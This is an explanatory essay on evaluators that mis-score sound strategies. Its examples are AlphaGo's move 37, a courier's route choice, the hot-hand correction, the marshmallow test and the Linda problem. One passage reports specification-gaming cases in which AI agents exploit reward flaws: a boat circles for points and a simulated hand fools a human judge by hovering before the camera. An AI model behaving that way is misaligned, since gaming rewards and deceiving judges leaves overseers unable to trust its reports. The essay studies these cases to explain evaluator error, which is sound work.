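# When evaluators penalize sound strategies because their own model of the task is wrong

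## How an evaluator can punish the right decision

An evaluator is anyone or anything that scores behavior, such as a teacher marking an exam, a suite of software tests, or a program that has learned to predict what human judges like. Every evaluator relies on assumptions about the task, and if those assumptions are wrong, the evaluator can give correct behavior a low score. Psychologists have long debated whether some well-known human "biases" are really errors of this kind by the experimenters. In artificial intelligence, the problem has practical consequences because developers use scores to train systems as well as to rank them.

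### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then one of the best players in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever ends with more territory wins. Move 37 of the second game, a stone AlphaGo placed diagonally against one of Lee's, became famous. Google DeepMind (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. That is the company's own account ten years later, and at least one account from the week of the match is milder. Michael Redmond, the professional who gave the English commentary, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move "really took me by surprise", and did not call it an error. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, writes that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would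 play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer the move, and he lost the game. The match report in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes move 37 as the apparent turning point.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that preceded the Seoul match. One neural network, the policy network, learned from 30 million positions in human games to predict the move an expert would make. Another, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a given position. The program then searched through possible continuations. At each step it followed the move with the highest sum of its average value in the search so far and a bonus. The bonus was proportional to the policy network's probability for the move and shrank each time the search visited it. A move that experts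 hardly ever play started with almost no bonus, so the program would choose it only if the search found that its value was high.

The programmers had told Redmond that move 37 began with odds of about one in ten thousand, at the edge of the search. (David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, gave the same odds for Lee's surprising move 78 in game four, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player*.) A grader who scored AlphaGo's moves by their resemblance to expert play would have given move 37 close to the lowest mark.

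AlphaGo also puzzled onlookers by giving points away. During training, as Silver and colleagues explain, the program received no reward until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If the chance of winning is p, the expected reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, regardless of the margin of victory. Suppose one move wins by a single point 95 times in 100 and another wins by 20 points 85 times in 100. The expected rewards are 0.90 and 0.70, so the first move is better. A human player usually prefers the larger margin, as IEEE Spectrum notes, partly as insurance against a later mistake. Chouard, a *Nature* editor who reported from Seoul, described AlphaGo losing material in this way. The vice president of the American Go Association told him that some of the odd-looking moves may have fooled Lee into underrating the program in game one.

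Some Go players doubted at the time that those moves were sound. A participant in the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016) pointed out that a smaller lead makes any future mistake more dangerous, and that many of the moves such programs make when ahead look silly rather than safe. The objection has force. If a win is certain either way, giving up a point has no effect on a win-or-lose reward, and the program has simply picked one of several equally good moves. If the win is not quite certain, the lost point may matter. The slack moves are therefore a weaker example than move 37, and not all of them can be defended on the grounds that the program maximizes its chance of winning.

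Game five has a better documented instance. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a whole group of its stones die, which looked like a blunder. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo before the Seoul match, went through the program's data afterwards. He reports in *Game 5* that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances had barely moved. The dead stones made an attack elsewhere on the board workable, and by move 68 the estimate was above 70%. Fan still calls the exchange foolish from the standpoint of a human looking for the best move, and thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game there.

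One should be careful with that kind of evidence, since it uses AlphaGo's own estimate to show that AlphaGo was right. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the match log kept by DeepMind's chief executive, records that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 of game four, straight after Lee's surprise move. The British Go Association describes strange moves towards the end of that game, when AlphaGo estimated that it was behind. Those moves lost points, and AlphaGo resigned. A commentator who distrusted every strange move would have been right about these, despite being wrong about move 37.

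### The condition, and a courier

Call the evaluator's picture of the task its *assumed model*. It covers the facts, what the agent did, the payoffs and which solutions are allowed. A *sound strategy* is behavior that does at least as well as the alternatives in the real environment, given what the agent could know. Write V(A) for the average payoff of strategy A in the real environment and V′(A) for its average payoff in the assumed model. The evaluator punishes the right decision when

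V(A) ≥ V(B), yet V′(A) < V′(B).

In words, A does at least as well as B in the world and worse in the evaluator's picture of the world. (Psychologists who hold that a strategy is rational to the degree that it fits the environment of its use, a view that goes by the name of ecological rationality, also put the weight on V.)

A courier has to cross a river. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open and 60 if it is closed, while a detour always takes 20. The dispatcher who rates the courier believes the bridge is open with probability 0.95, and so expects it to take 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 12.5 minutes. The dispatcher therefore thinks the detour is 7.5 minutes slower and marks the courier down for taking it. But the courier drives the route every day and knows that the true probability is 0.3. The bridge takes 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 45 minutes on average, so the detour saves an average of 25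 minutes.

If the bridge is open with probability p, crossing takes 60 − 50p minutes on average, which equals the detour's 20 minutes when p is 0.8. The dispatcher judges the routes wrongly because the estimate of 0.95 is above that threshold and the true probability of 0.3 is below it. A dispatcher who estimated 0.6 would be off by a factor of two but would still approve of the detour. One who estimated 0.85 when the truth was 0.75 would be nearly right about the bridge but would punish the correct choice, though the routes would differ by only 2.5 minutes on average. The size of an evaluator's factual error is therefore a poor guide to whether its ranking is wrong.

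A sound decision can also have an unlucky outcome. The bridge is open on three days in ten, and on those days a courier who takes the detour arrives ten minutes later than necessary. The decision is still sound unless the courier could have known the bridge was open. If a glance at a traffic sign would have shown whether it was, then looking first and choosing accordingly takes 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 minutes on average, and always taking the detour is no longer the best available strategy. The dispatcher can't tell from the courier's times which of them is right about the bridge, because the detour takes 20 minutes either way.

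### Four parts of a model that can be wrong

The courier's dispatcher is wrong about the facts of the environment. The people who doubted move 37 were too, in a slightly extended sense. They knew the rules and could see the stone, but they misjudged what the move would lead to.

An evaluator can also be wrong about what the agent did. Suppose the dispatcher has the right probability for the bridge but sees a ten-minute halt on the van's tracker and marks the courier down for taking a coffee break. The courier was waiting at a level crossing on the detour. Better information about the bridge would not correct that score.

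Mismatched payoffs are harder to judge, because they count as evaluator error only when the evaluator misstates the goal it is supposed to serve. Without that restriction, an agent could answer any bad mark by claiming a goal of its own. Suppose the company has promised its customers delivery within 30 minutes, and the dispatcher was right about the 0.95. The bridge still has the lower average time, but it misses the deadline one time in twenty, and the detour never does. If the deadline is what counts, the detour is the better choice, for the same reason that AlphaGo's likelier one-point win is better than a less likely win by 20. A dispatcher whose job is to make sure the company keeps its promise, but who scores average minutes instead, is wrong to mark the detour down. If the company cares about average minutes and only the courier cares about the deadline, the dispatcher has scored correctly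 and the two of them want different things.

In Go the restriction is easy to apply, because the rules count a win by the smallest margin as a win. A spectator who marked AlphaGo down for a thin but safe lead was using a standard that isn't in the rules. Designers can, however, build a program to value margin. KataGo, a leading open-source program, weighs the expected margin together with the chance of winning and plays for the largest margin it can get, as Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) explains in its report on a match that July. A slack endgame move that didn't lower AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning would therefore be a fault in KataGo. Outside Go, someone has to define winning before anyone can call an evaluator mistaken about it, and Chouard ended his report from Seoul with the caution that this would be a political matter and not one for engineers.

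The last part is the set of allowed solutions. If the evaluator's assumed model leaves out a strategy, the evaluator rejects it without weighing it, as when a dispatcher's software lists two approved routes and rejects a third that is faster than both. Go proverbs can have the same effect informally. One warns that stones on the second line from the edge bring only defeat. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, show a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along that line for only four points of territory. They write that most players would have rejected the idea at once. The stones kept White's forces apart, and AlphaGo slowly turned that into a winning advantage. The rules allowed these moves, but players who followed the proverb would have dismissed them without working out where they led. Baker and Fan were writing for DeepMind and chose games that make the program look good,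 but professionals also began to copy some of its unorthodox openings. One of them, Kim Jiseok, won a tournament game with a line that most players would not have considered.

### False rejection, false acceptance and reward hacking

A false rejection occurs when an evaluator scores a correct answer or a sound strategy as wrong. A false acceptance is the opposite error, when a wrong answer or a bad strategy passes. Reward hacking is a narrower kind of false acceptance, where the agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. A false acceptance can also be an accident, as when a student guesses the right option on a multiple-choice test.

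*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the phrase in its title for much the same thing and collects around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, so the human judge thought it had succeeded. That judge was wrong about what the agent did, like the dispatcher with the tracker, but this error favored the agent.

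One flaw can produce both errors at once. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The designers wanted the boat to finish quickly, but the highest-scoring policy was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly, so a boat that raced to the finish would have scored lower than one that never finished. This fits the formal condition exactly, with racing to the finish as A and circling as B. Whenever an evaluator ranks two strategies in the wrong order, it overrates one and underrates the other. Pass-or-fail marking can produce one error without the other, because a strict test can reject many correct answers and still never accept a wrong one.

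Rewarding a bad strategy is easier to notice than penalizing a sound one. A boat going in circles with a record score looks absurd, so somebody investigates, but a sound strategy with a low score looks like an agent that failed. When the behavior is merely surprising, it may be hard to tell which error the evaluator is making. Krakovna and colleagues put move 37 and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two types apart.

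### How scores train AI systems

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try things, giving it a numerical reward, and shifting it towards whatever earned more. For most tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a good outcome is often easier to recognize than to specify, and developers make use of this by asking people to judge.

A reward model learns from such human judgments to predict how good an output is. Typically, raters see two outputs and pick the better one. The reward model gives each output a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) matches how often raters prefer A to B. Equal scores mean that raters are evenly split, and a large gap means that they nearly all prefer the same output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses those scores as the reward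 to train the system towards what raters prefer. If the raters misunderstand the task, the reward model learns their mistake, and it may add errors of its own on outputs unlike any they judged.

A verifier is a program or model that marks an output right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference answer or running tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains on those marks. The system attempts a problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that the verifier passed more likely. RLVR suits mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often mechanical.

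AlphaGo's self-play training is much like training against reference answers, with a win or a loss as the mark. That mark could not be wrong, because the rules of Go define winning. A reference answer is only somebody's record of the right answer, so it may contain a mistake. Even if it doesn't, the comparison may fail to match 0.5 with one half. Either way, a correct attempt gets the same mark as a wrong one, and training makes the system less likely to repeat it.

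## The hot hand: a belief judged against a miscalculated standard

Reference answers can be wrong outside computing too. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky published *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, which tested whether a player who has just made several shots in a row is more likely than usual to make the next one. Nearly all players, coaches and fans believed this, and called it having a hot hand. The study found no sign of it and called the belief a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". That conclusion stood for about thirty years, until the economists Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) showed in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy* that the study had compared the players' shooting results with the wrong number.

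### The experiment at Cornell

The psychologists first looked at game records and found no streakiness in a season of shots by nine Philadelphia 76ers or in the free throws of nine Boston Celtics. Game records are hard to interpret, though, because defenders close in on a player who has been scoring. The 76ers' shooting even dipped after several hits, and later studies found that such a dip disappears with even partial adjustment for defensive pressure and shot location.

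The main evidence was therefore a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams. The experimenters found the distance at which each player made about half of their shots, and marked two arcs at that distance, one on each side of the basket. The players shot for money and changed position after every shot. Each took 100 shots, except three who took fewer. Before each shot, the shooter and an observer bet on whether it would go in.

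The psychologists then calculated what percentage of shots each player made right after three or more hits in a row, and right after three or more misses in a row. On average, the players made 49% of their shots after the hits and 45% after the misses. By the psychologists' test, a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time even if nobody ever got hot (p = 0.49).

Other people soon repeated this as settled. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote of hot hands that "no such phenomenon exists", and in 2013 the economist Larry Summers admonished Harvard's basketball team for believing in them, as the blog post *The original hot hand preprint* (2015) recalls. Daniel Kahneman, Tversky's chief collaborator, called the belief a "massive and widespread cognitive illusion". *Hot hand 1, WSJ 0* (Gelman, 2016) corrects a book reviewer who still wrote that Tversky had shown the hot hand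 to be a myth. Players didn't accept it. Stephen Curry, who once made 105 three-pointers in a row after a practice, said the researchers "don't know what they're talking about at all", according to Nautilus.

### Three coin flips

Suppose a player makes exactly half of his shots, and earlier shots have no effect on later ones, so his shots are like flips of a fair coin. The psychologists took this as their null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test is designed to refute, and reasoned that such a player should hit equally often after hits and after misses. This is false for a record of limited length, although Miller and Sanjurjo found that nearly all the researchers and students they asked had the same intuition about coins. Three flips are enough to show the error.

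Flip a fair coin three times and look only at the flips that come straight after a head. There are eight equally likely sequences.

| Sequence | Flips that come after a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Two of the sequences have no flip to count. The shares in the other six add up to 2½, so the average share is 2½ ÷ 6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Across the whole table, though, 4 of the 8 flips that come after a head are heads, as expected from a fair coin. The average share is lower because it gives every sequence equal weight, so HHH, which has two of those four heads, counts no more than HTT, which has a single tail after a head.

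Miller and Sanjurjo prove that the expected share falls short of the true probability in any record of three or more flips, as long as the streak is at least two flips shorter than the record. In their proof, someone picks at random one of the flips that come after a head. Suppose the person picks the second of three flips. If it was a tail, it was the only candidate, so the person was certain to pick it. If it was a head, the third flip was also a candidate, and the person would have picked the second only half the time. A tail is therefore twice as likely as a head, so the chance of a head is 1/3. If the person picks the third flip, the chance of a head is still 1/2, because no later flip can become a candidate. The person picks each of these two flips half the time, so the expected share is again ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 5/12.

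The bias grows with the length of the streak. After five heads in a row, a sixth head means the next flip is counted too, while a tail rules out the next five flips because a new run of five has to build up first. In simulations of 100-flip records by Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, the shortfall is half a percentage point after one head, 1.6 points after two, 4.1 after three and 9 after four. Miller and Sanjurjo calculate an expected share of 0.35 after five heads, a shortfall of 15 points. The shortfall disappears as the record gets longer, but 100 shots are not nearly enough to remove it.

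### The Cornell data, corrected

The psychologists had subtracted the share of hits after three misses from the share after three hits. The bias makes the share after three hits too low and the share after three misses too high, so the expected difference for a coin-like player with 100 shots is −8 percentage points, not 0. The Cornell players hit 49% after three hits and 45% after three misses. Their difference of +4 points is 12 points above the one expected from a coin-like player.

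Miller and Sanjurjo then corrected each player's result using that player's shooting percentage. One player never hit three in a row, which leaves 25. The correction raises their average difference from +3 to +13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7 (p < 0.01). For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 percentage points above the median. After the correction, 19 of the 25 players shot better after hits than after misses. The average difference is +5.4 points if a streak means two shots and +10 if it means four, although the result for four is weaker (p = 0.07).

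They also ran a permutation test, which compares a player's record with rearrangements of the same hits and misses. The rearranged records have the same bias as the real one, so the test needs no correction. The real records were again streakier than chance would explain (p < 0.01).

A *normative standard* is the rule of logic, probability or decision theory that philosophers and psychologists use to decide whether a judgment is right or wrong. The psychologists' standard in 1985 was reasonable, since somebody who sees a hot hand in shots that behave like coin flips is mistaken. But they miscalculated what coin flips would look like in their own experiment. They expected a difference of 0 when they should have expected about −8, so they called people irrational for a belief that the same data, correctly read, support. Their error was about the imaginary world without hot hands that they compared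 with the real one, unlike the dispatcher's error in the courier example, which was about a real bridge.

The correction also reverses two later studies that had seemed to confirm the original result. A close replication from 2013, with Olympic players, had found a difference of about −2 points. Those players took only 40 shots each, so coin flips would have given a difference of about −20, and the corrected figure is +18. Miller and Sanjurjo had to derive this figure from published averages because the researchers declined to share their raw data. A 2003 analysis of four years of the NBA's three-point contest had also found no hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo collected data from 28 years of the contest and found a corrected difference of +8 points.

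| Shooters | Shots per player | Corrected difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic players, 2013 replication | 40 | +18 |
| Cornell players, 1985 | 100 for most | +13 |
| 33 players in the NBA three-point contest | at least 100 | +8 |
| 6 players in a 1979 experiment | 540 | +7 |
| 8 semi-professionals tested by Miller and Sanjurjo | over 900 | +4 |

The estimates are smaller where each player took more shots. This may be a coincidence, since the players and settings differ, but it is a reason not to take 13 or 18 points at face value. Miller and Sanjurjo argue that all the estimates are, if anything, too low. Some runs of hits are luck, so a run is only a rough sign that a player is hot. An average over players also combines those who get hot with those who may never get hot.

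### Is the weighting artificial?

The computer scientist Gusfield (2018), in *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips*, objects to how the press explained the discovery. In the 16 possible sequences of four flips, 24 heads are followed by another flip, and exactly half of those next flips, 12, are heads. The *New York Times* gave the share of heads followed by another head as 40.5%, but that figure appears only if one calculates the share for each sequence and then averages the shares with equal weight. Gusfield compares this to splitting American houses into a handful with more than 30 bathrooms and all the rest, averaging each group, then averaging the two averages. In his view, nobody made a mathematical error in 1985. The two sides disagree about whether the unit of analysis should be a single shot or a whole record.

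Gusfield is right about the newspapers. But the 1985 test already used equal weighting, since it averaged one difference per player, and he explains why one player's record from one game should be compared with a number below 50%. A bet that Miller and Sanjurjo describe illustrates the same point. A ticket costs $5. Someone flips a coin four times and looks at the flips that come right after a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of them are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or there are no such flips, they start again. Only four of the ten sequences that settle the bet are winners, so the ticket is worth $4, even though the bet looks fair. Miller and Sanjurjo also pooled the shots of all the Cornell players and got similar results.

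### Too few shots

Ritzwoller and Romano accept that the bias is real but argue that the corrected data prove less than they seem to. In their own permutation tests, the Cornell players as a group are significantly streaky for streaks of two and three shots, but not for one or four. Much of the evidence comes from one man, Shooter 109. He missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, and then made 16 in a row. Without him, only the group test for streaks of three is still significant. He is also the only one of the 26 players whose record consistently stands out after correcting for the number of players tested.

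Ritzwoller and Romano then ask how likely the experiments were to detect a hot hand of a plausible size, which statisticians call the power of a test. Suppose half of all players are unaffected by their previous shots, while the other half shoot 3.8 percentage points better than usual after three hits in a row and 3.8 points worse after three misses in a row. They consider this a generous estimate of the effect, given how little NBA players differ from one another in shooting percentage. None of the four experiments they examined, including Cornell's, had an adequate chance of detecting it. They conclude that they can't tell from the data whether the typical effect is large or small.

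This seriously limits the claim that most players get hot, but it doesn't support the original verdict. If 100 shots per player are too few to reveal a moderate hot hand, then the failure to find one in 1985 was weak evidence against it, even apart from the bias. Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, concede that the reversal had relied largely on a single statistic and on data too sparse for testing individual players. They have since extended the analysis to four controlled experiments, including repeated sessions with the same players across a six-month gap.

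### Believing in it too much

People may still be wrong about how strong the hot hand is. The 1985 study also asked 100 basketball fans about an imaginary player who makes half his shots. On average, they expected him to make 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss. That 19-point gap, after a single shot, is larger than any corrected estimate for streaks of three. Ritzwoller and Romano warn that the question's wording may have suggested the answer, but Miller himself says in *The original hot hand preprint* that the fans' numbers don't look good. He thinks the professional players in the survey did much better.

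The Cornell bettors also seem to have predicted shots better than first reported. In 1985, the psychologists tested each bettor separately and reported that nobody could predict the shots. Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets and found that players' shooting percentage was about 7 points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit. In another experiment, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much each one's shooting improved after three hits in a row. They hadn't seen the shots, but their rankings matched the measured improvements fairly well (a correlation of 0.6 in absolute value).

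Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, says that the new analysis reopens the question of whether people overestimate the hot hand in basketball, but doesn't answer it. In two other sports, he finds evidence that the effect is real and that people overreact to it. Baseball players do perform better after a good run, but the improvement is too small to justify how often pitchers walk batters who have recently hit home runs. Darts players on a good run take more risky shots than they should. These are reasonable criticisms of how people use the belief, but the criticism in 1985 was that the hot hand didn't exist.

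Even if the hot hand is real, it doesn't settle what a team should do. Molyneux (2017), writing on Gelman's blog, argues that it matters for strategy only if someone can tell during play who is hot, or knows which players reliably get hot, and he has seen no evidence that anyone can do either in any sport. The bets and the teammates' rankings are some evidence against him, although they come from practice courts. In a game, the defenders have also seen a player make three shots in a row and may guard him more closely, so passing to him may be a poor choice even if he is hot.

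## The marshmallow test and the dispute over human biases

The psychologists who tested the hot hand had miscalculated. In most disputes about human biases, though, both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether it fits the situation people were in. In the marshmallow test, for example, the adults who score young children know whether and when the promised second treat will arrive, while the children can only guess.

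### Waiting for the second marshmallow

In the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel created in the 1960s, an adult gives a child a treat. The child can eat it now, or wait until the adult comes back and then have two. A child who eats it early counts as lacking self-control. Mischel and his colleagues found that children who held out longer later scored higher on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. They described waiting time as "an early indicator of an apparently long-term personal quality".

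Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, asked whether some children eat early because they doubt that the second treat will come. They recruited 28 children between three and a half and almost six years old, and began with an art project. An adult put a jar of worn crayons on the table and promised to fetch better art supplies if the child waited. Two and a half minutes later, half of the children got the new supplies. The other half got an apology and the old crayons. The adult then did the same with stickers. The jar was hard to open and the experimenters had superglued the first sticker into its envelope, so every child waited both times. Finally, the adult gave each child the marshmallow test and left for up to 15 minutes.

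Children waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average if the adult had kept both promises, and 3 minutes and 2 seconds if the adult had broken both. Nine of the 14 children in the first group waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 in the second. The two groups seemed equally cheerful at the start of the wait, so a bad mood probably doesn't explain the difference. In earlier studies, where children had no such experience with the adult, the average wait was about 6 minutes.

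To work out when a child should eat the treat at once, suppose that one marshmallow is worth 1, that the adult brings the second with probability p, and that the boredom and temptation of waiting subtract c. If the first marshmallow is safe, waiting adds p − c on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is greater than c. Kidd and colleagues also imagine a child in a crowded shelter who is used to having things stolen. If an adult who breaks the promise would also take the first marshmallow, waiting is worth 2p − c on average and eating is worth 1, so waiting is worthwhile only if p is greater than (1 + c)/2. With c at 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.65. A broken promise therefore justifies eating at once only if the child also dislikes waiting or has reason to fear losing the first treat.

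Every child got three more marshmallows at the end, whether or not they had waited, so the number a child received does not show whether that child chose well. A child whom the same adult had let down twice within about ten minutes had good reason to expect to be let down again.

Kidd and colleagues don't claim that self-control is irrelevant. They cite earlier experiments in which children waited almost four minutes longer when they couldn't see the treats. Hiding the treats doesn't make the adult more honest, so temptation must matter as well. Waiting time alone can't distinguish self-control from trust, because a trusting child with little self-control may wait as long as a patient child who expects to be cheated.

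The effect has held up, though at a smaller size. Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, repeated the art project with 75 children in three groups of 25. Children waited 734 seconds on average for an adult who had delivered the promised supplies and 535 seconds for one who hadn't, a gap of just over three minutes, compared with nine in the original study. They waited least, 394 seconds on average, for an adult who brought new supplies but announced that she was keeping the best ones for herself. Children shared fewer coins with the two disappointing adults but were still willing to learn from them where an object was hidden. This looks more like a reaction to how someone had treated them than a general estimate of reliability. In a 2025 experiment, *Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*,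 five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure.

However, children may wait longer out of unease rather than trust. In *Who is running our experiments?*, St. Pierre, White and Johnson (2023) tested 159 children in the Toronto area and found that they waited longer when the experimenter was of a different race. The researchers had reasoned beforehand that distrust of a stranger would shorten the wait, while unease might lengthen it, because an anxious child feels less free to take the treat. The longer waits fit unease better than distrust.

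*Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* explains why even a child who starts to wait and then gives up may be reasoning well. Suppose the adult is equally likely to return after 5 minutes or after 45. At first, the expected wait is 25 minutes. If the adult hasn't returned after 5 minutes, the remaining wait is 40 minutes, so a child who was right to start waiting may now be right to stop.

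The test's reputation for predicting adult success has also weakened. The Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings* reports a 2018 study in which Tyler Watts and colleagues used a larger and more diverse sample and concluded that waiting may predict later outcomes less well than psychologists had thought.

### Linda and the meaning of "probable"

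In the early 1970s Tversky and Kahneman began collecting cases where people's judgments depart from logic and probability theory. They counted these departures as errors and attributed them to mental shortcuts, or heuristics. In their best-known case, participants read a description of a woman named Linda that makes her sound like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller. They then say which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

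About 80% choose the second answer, which breaks a rule of probability. The probability that Linda is both a bank teller and a feminist equals the probability that she is a bank teller multiplied by the probability that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller. The second number can't be more than 1, so the result can't be more than the probability that she is a bank teller. If there is a 5% chance that she is a bank teller and a 95% chance that she is a feminist if she is one, the chance of both is 4.75%. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

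The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a persistent critic of this approach, objects in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?* (2001) to "content-blind" standards, which researchers impose on a problem without analyzing what it is about. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported by evidence, and participants can reasonably assume that the experimenter described Linda for a reason. The description is irrelevant only if "probable" is read mathematically. When researchers ask instead how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the share of people who make the error falls to between 0 and 20%. In another experiment, people restated the question in their own words. Those given the original version mostly used words such as "plausible" and "conceivable", while those given the version about 100 women mostly used mathematical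 terms.

Whether "feminist bank teller" is a mistake depends on which question the participant was answering. It is a poor bet, since it can't win unless "bank teller" wins as well, but it is a sensible answer if the question is which description the evidence supports. If participants were answering that question, the experimenters mistook a sensible answer for an error.

But neither experiment proves that participants took "probable" to mean "plausible". The version about 100 women removes an ambiguous word, but it also makes it easier to see that the feminist bank tellers are a subset of the bank tellers, so people who had made a real mistake would do better with it too. The paraphrases also fit Tversky and Kahneman's theory that people replace a hard question about probability with an easier one about resemblance, since someone who does this would also paraphrase "probable" as "plausible".

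### Small worlds

Gigerenzer's broader argument is about where the classical rules of rational choice apply. In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, an agent assigns a probability to every possible state of the world and a value to every outcome. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. Gigerenzer (2024) points out in *The rationality wars* that Savage meant this as a standard only for "small worlds", such as roulette, in which the agent knows all the possible states and consequences in advance. Savage thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen things can happen, or where a problem is too complex for anyone to work out the best action. Planning the shortest round trip through 61 towns is already too complex, because there are more possible routes than atoms in the universe.

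Gigerenzer and his colleagues study which simple heuristics work in which environments outside small worlds. Their research underlies ecological rationality, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon. He compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors.

Savage's restriction to small worlds doesn't justify the usual answer about Linda, because there are only two statements to compare and nothing unforeseen could make her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The defense of that answer depends on what "probable" means. The marshmallow test is less like a small world, since the adult may come back late, empty-handed or not at all, and a four-year-old doesn't know the odds.

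Some textbook problems look like small worlds only because the text leaves things out. In Tversky and Kahneman's cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to an accident at night says the cab was blue, and witnesses identify the color correctly 80% of the time. The official answer is (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or a 41% chance that the cab was blue. But a witness who knows that most cabs are green may say "blue" only when quite sure, which makes the testimony stronger evidence. Gigerenzer cites an analysis by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum in which the correct answer ranges from 20% to 80%, depending on what the witness knew and how they decided what to say. The formula is correct, but the problem doesn't give enough information to determine which numbers belong in it.

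### Replies to Gigerenzer

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996, accusing Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", or refusing to call any answer correct. They noted that they had themselves reported in 1983 that asking for frequencies reduces the error, and argued that it does so by making it easy to see that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers. When one group of participants estimated the number of bank tellers and another estimated the number of feminist bank tellers, the average estimate was again higher for feminist bank tellers. No participant contradicted themselves, but the two averages can't both be right. This is a strong reply to the claim that the fallacy is only a matter of wording, but a weaker one to the point about the cab problem, where the official answer depends on facts the problem doesn't supply.

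In studies from the late 1990s, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students with higher SAT scores were more likely to give the textbook answers on many problems, including Linda. This is evidence for the textbook standards, because it would be odd for the ablest reasoners to favor standards that were simply wrong. But on some problems, such as the one about the cabs, the abler students were no more likely to give the textbook answer. Able students may also be good at guessing what a test-setter wants, so the finding doesn't settle whether the standards are right.

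In 2000 the philosopher Peter Vranas agreed with Gigerenzer that researchers had often assumed without argument that a problem has one correct answer, but he insisted that rules such as the conjunction rule are "content-neutral" and apply to every problem, including the Linda problem. Gigerenzer replied with a story about a psychiatrist who told his patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% probability of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in ten would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Both readings obey the rules of probability. Vranas is right that the rules hold whatever the subject, but one has to look at the content to tell which probability a person means, or whether they mean a probability at all.

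The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop, who named the dispute the "rationality wars", argued in 2002 that the two camps disagree less than they say and differ mostly in whether they emphasize the failures or the successes of human reasoning. Gigerenzer answers that the dispute is about what should count as good reasoning, not how much of it there is. He has a point about the cab problem, where the two sides would mark the same answer differently. The philosophers seem right on other questions. For instance, both camps accept that people do better on the Linda problem when the question is about frequencies.

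Some of the disagreement may come from how the experiments were run. A 1967 review of more than 160 experiments found that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians, but within seven years Tversky and Kahneman were arguing the opposite. In *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) examined 604 experiments and found that newer experiments mostly used written scenarios, while older ones let people learn from experience over many trials. Neither method is fairer in general, because people learn from experience but also have to make some decisions once, from a written description.

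### Does being illogical cost anything?

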